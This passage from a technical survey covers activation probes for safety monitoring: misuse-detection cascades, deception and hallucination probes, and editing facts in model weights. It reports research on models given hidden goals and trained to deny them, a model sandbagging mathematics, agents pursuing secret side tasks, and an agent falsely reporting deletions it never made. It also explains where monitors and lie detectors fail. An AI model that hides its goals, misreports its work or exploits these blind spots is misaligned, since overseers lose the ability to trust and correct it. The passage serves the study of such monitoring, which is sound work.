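The lowest error came from sending about 8% of cases to Flash, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The team estimates that a cascade can achieve a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's running cost. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, if those prompts were of average length, so the estimate presumably refers to a setting that sends fewer. The evidence for a large saving is stronger than the evidence for a lower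 error, because the uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap and the team compared the settings on the test data.

A cascade can greatly reduce the false alarms that come from searching for rare harm. Take again the service with 10 million requests a day, where a detector, here a probe, catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises about 100,000 false alarms. Now suppose a language model with the same error rates rereads everything the probe flags, and the system raises an alarm only if both agree. If the two make their mistakes independently, the system catches 81 harmful requests and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is

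81 / (81 + 1,000) ≈ 7.5%,

compared with 0.09% for the probe alone. At two minutes an alarm, human review takes 36 hours a day instead of about 3,300, and the language model reads only 1% of traffic. In exchange, the number of missed requests rises from 10 to 19.

Assuming that the two detectors' false alarms are independent is optimistic, because a harmless request that confuses one may well confuse the other. In Google's figures, Flash wrongly flagged 14.09% of short harmless security questions but only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, and the selected probe also did much worse on the security questions. Suppose 1% of the service's harmless requests are such questions. The probe would wrongly flag about 6,700 of them and 69,300 other harmless requests, and Flash would wrongly confirm about 1,150 of these 76,000. If the false alarms were independent, Flash would wrongly confirm only about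 330, which is 76,000 times its average false positive rate.

For harmful requests, overlapping mistakes do less damage. If the language model misses only requests that the probe also misses, the cascade in the example catches 90 harmful requests instead of 81. However, requests that the probe dismisses never reach the language model, so developers need to set the probe's lower threshold cautiously and accept many unnecessary referrals.

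### Anthropic's probe for weapons requests

Anthropic's system checks both the user's request and the model's answer to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wanted to make the company's earlier safeguards use less compute and be less intrusive. The first published version increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

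A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it must give a score at every token, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening paragraph and only one then gives dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, because the same text appears once with a harmful label and once with a harmless one.

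Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. Their probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector ψ_t and gives token t the score z_t = W·ψ_t + b. They average this score over the latest 16 tokens, so that one unusual token has little effect. They then multiply the penalty at each token by a weight

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ),

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ is 1. With these weights, a token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as a token with a score of −4. The probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless at almost no cost. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation is expensive in training, as it would be in use, where a single alarm stops the answer. Removing either change let more harmful answers through.

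Both companies' probes average over a short stretch of text, 10 tokens at Google and 16 at Anthropic, and react to the highest value. Google's probes use one layer of the model, while Anthropic's probe did best with every layer. Using all the layers still takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, compared with billions for a separate language model.

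Researchers tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had invited to get past its safeguards. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Harmful answers got past the probe in about 1.4% of the exchanges. The probe nearly matched a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller language models, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

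Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding a probe to a text classifier may therefore help more than adding a second text classifier, even if the probe is no more accurate by itself.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange, and suspicious ones go to the Haiku classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result only if their scores differ enough, whereas in Google's cascade the language model's output alone determines the result for the cases it receives.

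Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real conversations without acting on the results. The probe referred about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. It needed about one-fortieth of the computation of a version in which a single language model checked every exchange. An intermediate version with two language models and no probe flagged 0.036% of traffic but needed eight times as much computation as the system with the probe.

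Determined adversaries remain a problem for every classifier that Google and Anthropic tested. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, Anthropic's testers found one serious weakness in the finished system, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the version without a probe. Cunningham and colleagues call the finished system their most robust, but one weakness is too few to establish this. The 95% range for its rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all three older systems in the comparison.

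### Why a probe works better as a first filter

Probes perform much worse at low false positive rates than their AUROC suggests. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences. This category is broader than misuse and includes, for example, a patient asking for medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the team tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and records of models using software tools.

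The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, close to that of language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they needed about a millionth of the computation. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They recommend using probes as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20 to 40% is acceptable because a second detector checks the cases they flag.

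Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A second-stage language model that reads the whole sentence could correct this kind of error.

One cascade sends the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averages the two scores. With several of the language models tested, it performed as well as the model alone, using a third to a half of the computation. It did not beat the strongest model, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but it came close with much less computation.

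This method of choosing cases would need to change for live traffic. The test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary. If only 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, the median request is an ordinary one, and the language model would review cases that were never in doubt. Google's two thresholds avoid this problem because they depend on a request's score, not its rank. Anthropic's probe refers every exchange that scores above a fixed threshold.

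### How much training data a probe needs

Developers who want to monitor for a new kind of misuse seldom have many real examples, so they often ask a language model to write them. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 real, labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved its performance. With more of these examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The fine-tuned language models did not get the same extra examples, and they might have improved as much if they had.

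Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations. The probes were meant to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that followed the user's instruction. On Gemma 3 27B, when the model writing the training conversations was given a description of the test conversations, reducing the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths on average for the first two tasks and by as much as 0.21 for instruction following.

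The difference came mainly from how well the probes generalized from one kind of conversation to others. Within any single kind, such as unjustified refusals, the probes made half of their eventual improvement after about 7 to 17 examples. Once trained on one kind, a probe for high-stakes situations also worked on the others, but an instruction-following probe often did not, so it needed examples of every kind.

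Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning a dataset. A developer lists the K kinds of conversation the probe must handle, generates examples of each, and measures T, the AUROC of a probe that trains on one kind and meets the others. The mixed dataset must then be larger than the dataset for a single kind by a factor of about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

R is 1 when knowledge transfers perfectly (T = 1) and K when it does not transfer at all (T = 0.5). For instruction following, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, the rule gives an R of 3, but the measured value was about 5. The rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets with real examples and 8 of 13 with synthetic ones.

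These results are for AUROC, so they do not show how much data a probe needs to perform well at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Checking that a probe achieves such a low rate also takes far more data than training it.

### Whether the same text always gets the same verdict

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, vary slightly with how a company runs it. Because computers round the results of arithmetic, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. That order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests a chip processes together, so the same prompt may produce slightly different activations when the service is busy. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 probes in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three levels of numerical precision.

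Changing the batch size or precision altered 0.076% of verdicts from probes that read the end of the user's prompt, and 2.8% from probes that read the 20th token of the model's answer. Most of the changes at the 20th token occurred because the model had written something different. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that choice. Where the text differed between runs, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where it stayed the same.

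Google's probes read only the prompt, so this evidence suggests that rounding should have little effect on them. Anthropic's probe reads answers, and a user who asks the same question twice may receive two different answers with different verdicts. Each verdict may be correct for its text, but a team may be unable to reproduce an old alarm by sending the prompt again. Khatri suggests either making text generation independent of batch size or running the saved text through the model under fixed conditions.

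Most of the changes did not show up in overall accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by 0.31 percentage points on average, about one-ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. A team therefore has to compare individual verdicts to find the changes. The study also used easy tasks, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and spam from ordinary text messages. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they work at low false positive rates and on harder cases. Even a small share of changed verdicts could matter to a system like Anthropic's, which flags only 0.05% of traffic.

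### What the companies have not published about live use

Kramár and colleagues do not report how many requests Google's probes flag in live use, how many of those flags are correct, or what happens to a flagged request. The error rates in their paper come from test sets, whose mix of prompts differs from what Gemini receives.

Anthropic has published more, because the shadow deployment produced a referral rate and a flag rate on real conversations. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the flag rate implies a false positive rate not much higher than 0.05%. A service with 10 million requests a day would therefore refuse up to about 5,000 harmless ones daily. Cunningham and colleagues do not report what share of the flagged conversations were harmful, or how much real misuse the system missed.

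Companies can't easily measure how often a probe misses harmful requests in live use. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a team that reads 100,000 randomly chosen conversations should expect to find only one, far too few to estimate how often the probe fails. The team could instead send known harmful requests through the live system and count how many the probe misses. That would test the thresholds and software under real conditions, but only for the kinds of misuse the team had already thought of.

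## Can probes tell when a model is deceiving or mistaken?

A person can label examples for a misuse probe by reading each request and judging whether it is harmful, but labeling a lie depends on facts about the model that may not appear in the conversation. Suppose a user asks two models whether they have a hidden goal of promoting a certain cloud provider, and both answer "No". If a developer trained that goal into only the first model, its denial may be a lie, while the second model's denial is true.

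A model is mistaken when it asserts something false without representing it as false, and it lies when it asserts something it does represent as false. In the Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic effort to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. They count a model as having a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

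A web search is often enough to identify a mistake. Identifying a lie takes evidence about the model's beliefs, and identifying strategic deception takes evidence about its goals as well.

### A deception probe and its replication

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a linear probe on factual statements that followed an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?* They cut the last five words off each statement and trained the probe on the activations of the last five remaining tokens. To score an answer, they averaged the probe's scores over all its tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests included a simulated trading firm, where the model plays a trading bot that can act on an inside tip. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information.

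Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues at UK AISI could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. When they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

The error was in how the code set the threshold. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the harmless answers and took the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Suppose 10 answers have 10 tokens each, all scoring 3, and 90 answers have 1,000 tokens each, all scoring 0. Only 100 of the 90,100 tokens score above 0, so a threshold just above 0 flags fewer than 1% of tokens but 10% of answers.

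Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detection gets easier as models become more capable. They asked 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions with instructions to lie or be honest, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Four detectors did better on more capable models: the rebuilt probe, a language model that read the written reasoning, a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a new probe that reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?" Instructed lies like these are the easiest kind to produce and perhaps the easiest to detect.

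### Lies that the detectors miss

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, divided into seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven kinds of probe on four of these datasets, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each dataset, the table gives AUROC for a linear probe trained on other data and for a probe trained on half of that dataset and tested on the other half. Both probes read activations about two-thirds of the way through the model.

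| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example claiming to be human, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it learned in training and has to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity, when the user has a harmful purpose | 0.31 | 0.82 |
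| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing, because the probe usually scores honest answers above lies. Reversing its output would give 0.87, but a developer would need labelled lies of this kind to know to do that. Choosing the right layer in advance is just as hard. The same type of probe, placed one-fifth of the way through the model, scored 0.64 instead of 0.31 on the multiple-choice lies, but only 0.40 on the gender secret.

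The high scores in the last column show that something in the activations separates lies from honest answers within each dataset, but it may not be dishonesty. In the dataset on hazardous knowledge, every lie is a denial, so a probe trained on it could score well partly by recognising denials.

A language model that reads the transcript was the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench, but it also failed when models denied having hazardous knowledge. A model that denies knowing how to culture a pathogen may be telling the truth, and the transcript doesn't show whether it is.

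Lies that come from training rather than from an instruction are also hard to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and to deny them when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The rebuilt probe's median fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones, and the new probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the test included only lies where the lying model's written reasoning showed the relevant belief.

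The rebuilt probe failed partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC on the trained models was still 0.75, so it tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold that Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary requests no longer separated the two.

### The argument from missing ground truth

Smith and colleagues argue that no one can yet establish how well a detector of strategic deception works. (Chughtai worked on both this critique and the 2025 probe.) They start from the uncontroversial premise that measuring a detector's error rates requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

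They next claim that the examples must show strategic deception, because a detector that works on simpler behaviour may not work on this more dangerous kind. An opossum that plays dead is following a reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other player will conclude. A model that a researcher has fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably behaving more like the opossum. Reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside a model.

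To tell deception from error, researchers need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They can infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior by assuming that it wants food or safety. With a chatbot, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and nearly all its behavior consists of making statements, so they rarely see it act against its own words.

The remaining premise is that the usual ways of making a model lie leave its beliefs and goals uncertain. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to assure the president that no documents are missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini maintained this so firmly under questioning that they think the prompt had changed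 its belief, which would make its answer honest. Gemma 3 27B had to answer a would-be bioweapon maker's question with a single letter. It chose a wrong one and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model intent on deceiving the user would be unlikely to reveal.

Researchers therefore cannot currently test whether a detector works on strategic deception. This does not show that detectors fail to detect it, and Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might generalise.

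Their objections to the obvious remedies are also strong. Researchers could label deception from the model's written reasoning, but then every positive example contains written scheming, and a probe might detect only that. They could train a known belief into a model, but they would still have to check that the training had worked. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it asserts is itself a form of lie detection, so test sets contain only lies that some method can already detect.

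Researchers can test for some beliefs indirectly, by checking their consequences. Cooney and colleagues took a model trained to treat its user as female and asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. On a set of such questions, their models based on Qwen 3.6 behaved as if they held the trained belief in 78% of cases. An older model, which other researchers had trained to treat the user as female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Results on such models are hard to interpret, because some of the statements counted as lies may be sincere.

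### Detecting known falsehoods instead

The best reply is to choose a target researchers can label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. They attribute a belief to a model if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output, if the model reliably states it once some pressure to say otherwise is removed, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. They call a false statement contextual when the evidence is in the conversation, and a person can label these statements by reading the conversation. They call other statements the model believes to be false introspective.

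Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained probes on 152,980 transcripts labelled from context and then tested them on introspective falsehoods. The probes included a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens together. In one test, they selected exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to pressure it into a different answer. In another, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. On the political questions, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest, but the researchers had dropped answers that their judge did not rate as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

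They also used seven of Cooney and colleagues' models with hidden behaviours and added one of their own. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, so better training data and larger probes detected much of what the earlier probes had missed. However, a much simpler method did equally well. It compares the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" when asked "Did you respond truthfully?" Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

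The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal, and they report that AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but the case shows that the ground-truth problem remains, because either the probe or the label could be wrong when they disagree.

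Their reply therefore succeeds only in part. It makes detectors of known falsehoods testable, and many harmful deceptions involve at least one such falsehood. But it doesn't cover misleading statements that are literally true, and it establishes nothing about a model's goals, though a company may not need to know those. Cooney and colleagues consider it well out of reach for detectors to support confident claims about what a model believes, which they call the strong hope. They find it plausible that detectors will help auditors find bad behaviour alongside other tools, which they call the weak hope.

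### Agents that hide what they have done

Monitoring agents depends less on such claims, because an agent's actions leave a record. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and used a probe to read the answer from the agent's activations. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitor, which read the agent's actions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the language model monitor did.

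These are the best results so far for deception probes on large models, but the comparison has limits. The language models could not see the agent's reasoning, and seeing it often makes monitoring easier. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the same data they used to test it. For the longest tasks, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid false alarms, and a company would not always know which question to ask. The agents were also following instructions to carry out the second task, so Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play still apply.

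*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that nobody had told to lie. The agents worked in simulated email, shopping and payment applications under pressures such as a faulty tool or a notice from an authority. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails. A language model compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done.

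A probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 runs by Gemini, of which 37 contained such a claim. It caught 7 of the 37 at a false positive rate of 1% per turn, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false positives on different turns were independent, a 5% rate would flag about 56% of honest runs of that length, and a 1% rate would flag about 15%.

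Zhang and colleagues fed the finished transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe had no access to Gemini's own activations, which are not public, so it cannot have used anything that Gemini represented but did not write down. The natural baseline is therefore a language model that reads the same transcript, but the published probe results don't include that comparison.

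### What else a probe may be tracking

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of training examples. If the deceptive examples are more often about crime, contain more denials or read more like fiction, the probe can score well by tracking topic, wording or role-play instead of deception. Testing on more examples from the same source will not reveal this.

Negation is one known confound. Earlier work that Moustafa and colleagues discuss found that "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activations, so a probe for false statements may respond to the word "not". Moustafa and colleagues tested a probe that tries to correct for this by finding separate directions for truth and negation. Its average AUROC over the four datasets was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary linear probe. Either negation was not the main problem or the correction did not carry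 over to new kinds of lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their training data to keep probes from relying on cues such as topic, wording or length. They took conversations with an honest or a deceptive answer and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or a false reply. The data include all four combinations of answer and reply, so a deceptive answer can precede an honest reply, and "Yes" is sometimes true and sometimes false. A probe that tracks only the topic or the word "Yes" gets half of these cases wrong. The researchers also controlled for conversation length and the number of messages.

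They often apply a second control when they use the probe. They score the conversation T once with each possible reply to "Did you respond truthfully?" and take the difference:

c = f(T, "Yes") − f(T, "No").

If any conversation about poisons raises the probe's score f by 3, the increase appears in both terms and cancels out. Some of the bias remains if the topic affects the two replies differently. The added question does not always help in practice. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), adding such an exchange greatly improved detection on one dataset for Llama models, made no difference on another, and reduced AUROC for Qwen models.

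A stricter test keeps the statement the same and changes only whether it is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, the probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Topic and wording cannot explain this result, but the models have different weights, so the probe could have detected some other trace of the training.

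A test on Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model comes closer to ruling that out. The model recommends a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but behaves normally with free users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, though the weights were the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that does not believe it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would learn nothing from the probe.

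Cooney and colleagues investigated why detectors failed on the gender secret by giving an ordinary model, as a control, the same secret through its instructions instead of through training. The rebuilt probe stayed near chance, so the training did not explain its failure. The new probe's balanced accuracy rose to 0.85, which suggests that the training had caused it to fail earlier.

Even a probe that passes such controls may become less informative if the model is trained against it.

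### Mistakes about facts

Ground truth is easier to establish for factual errors than for deception because people can check a claim against outside sources. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each of these items in the models' answers and label it as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens, because the error may be in only part of the item, such as the final digits of "born in 2002".

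They compared the probes with measures of the model's uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens it writes, and entropy is high when its probabilities are spread over many possible next tokens. Semantic entropy requires several answers to the same question, which are grouped by meaning to measure how much they disagree. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, with recall at a 10% false positive rate.

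| Method | AUROC, long factual answers | Recall, long factual answers | AUROC, medical answers | AUROC, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with model fine-tuning | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage on long answers is large, and it holds on the medical questions, which were not in the training data. It is less consistent elsewhere. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy beat the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92, and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on mathematics. Probes trained only on short trivia questions had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

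The probe in the last row uses small trainable additions to the model's weights, so it can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues found that penalizing changes to the model's output nearly removed this side effect, while AUROC on the smaller model stayed at 0.89.

They conclude that the probes are not reliable enough for production. A false positive rate of 10% per item is high for a long answer. If errors were independent, an answer with 20 correct names and dates would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. When they used the probe to make a model stop and abstain, the answers it did give were more accurate, but meaningfully reducing invented facts meant losing about half of the correct answers. The labels also contain errors. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items.

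Hallucination probes also work on text that another model wrote. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's probe on other models' answers, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on that model's own answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports detection from the activations of a separate observer model, so a company could check text from a model whose internals it cannot access. This suggests that the probes mostly detect claims that the reading model represents as doubtful, rather than a signal inside the writing model that it is guessing. The probes do worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to check them. *Grounding Probes* also cautions that its training and test data were labeled under the same annotation rules, so a good score does not show whether the probe tracks errors or the annotators' conventions.

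An agent's mistake may be a call to the wrong tool, which can do damage before anyone reads about it. The detector in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) uses final-layer activations from the same computation that produces the call, so the system can block the call or ask the user first. Reading other layers can be harder. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of 18 models, generated the calls with vLLM, a program for running models quickly. At the time, vLLM exposed only the last layer's activations, so the study had to run every prompt and response again in different software to get activations from the other layers.

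## Can a single fact be rewritten in a model's weights?

The dominant approach to fact editing is called locate-then-edit. Researchers first find the part of the model that recalls a fact, then calculate a change to the weights there. For Norvik, the fictional company that moved from Oslo to Bergen, they would look for the layers that supply "Oslo" when the model processes the company's name, then change one or more matrices so that these layers supply "Bergen".

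### Where causal tracing found facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known early method of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They located facts with causal tracing, the form of activation patching in the Space Needle example. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name and then restores one original activation at a time.

Meng and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 statements. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts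 about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### ROME's update

In a feed-forward block, the first matrix helps produce a vector k, the key, which depends on the subject. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key to give a value, Wk. On this view, W works like a table that maps keys to values, except that all the entries are stored in the same weights, so rewriting one entry can alter others.

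Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), needs a key and a new value. To get the key for Norvik, a researcher runs 50 short random texts ending in "Norvik" through the model and averages the vectors that reach W. The new value, v, comes from a search for the output that makes "Bergen" the most likely completion of "Norvik's headquarters are in the city of". A penalty in the search keeps the model's continuation of "Norvik is a" close to what it was. The weights then change in a single step:

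W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

W' is the edited matrix, and v − Wk is the value the researcher wants minus the value the old matrix gives. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in the table. Nobody can list those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the change along directions that many existing keys share. The denominator is a single number that scales the edit so that W'k equals v exactly. Of all the matrices that do this, W' has the smallest total squared error on the existing keys.

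A case with two dimensions shows the side effect. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). The old value for k is (1, 0), so the difference is (0, 1) and the change to W, written row by row, is

[[0, 0], [1, 0]].

The edited matrix maps k to (1, 1), as intended. But the edit also changes the values of other keys, such as (0.6, 0.8), which might belong to a company that the model represents in a similar way. That key's value was (0.6, 0.8) and is now (0.6, 1.4). Its dot product with k is 0.6, so its value changes by 60% as much as k's. Only keys perpendicular to k keep their original values.

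ROME did well on the tests of its time. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that a model initially finds unlikely, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They tested each edit separately and counted it as a success if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the model still preferred the right answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100% on the original prompts, but its score on similar subjects fell to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and said it was not meant for large-scale use.

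### Whether finding a fact helps to edit it

Meng and colleagues supported their choice of layer by showing that, averaged over many facts, edits generalised best in roughly the layers where causal tracing showed the largest effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, then edited each one with ROME at nine different layers.

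Tracing a fact to particular layers did little to predict where editing it would work best. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that editing methods change, for example in layers 16 to 20.

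The 94.7% probably reflects mostly failures at the last layer, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every other tested layer. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset. They also tried tasks that should depend more on a fact's location, such as erasing it or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

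Hase and colleagues suggest this happens because the residual stream is a sum, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. Tracing shows where information passes during a run, not where a change has the most effect. They do credit tracing with pointing to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best on average.

Some later work skips the first step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies fact editors to moral judgements, used ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit and did no tracing. An edit can therefore succeed without anyone having found where the model stores the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the location has been found.

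### Editing thousands of facts together

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts a whole batch. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of V₁ their desired values. The matrix R = V₁ − WK₁ then holds the differences between desired and current values, and the change to W is

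Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ has the same role as C in ROME. It is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text, multiplied by a factor λ, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight the old entries get relative to the new ones.

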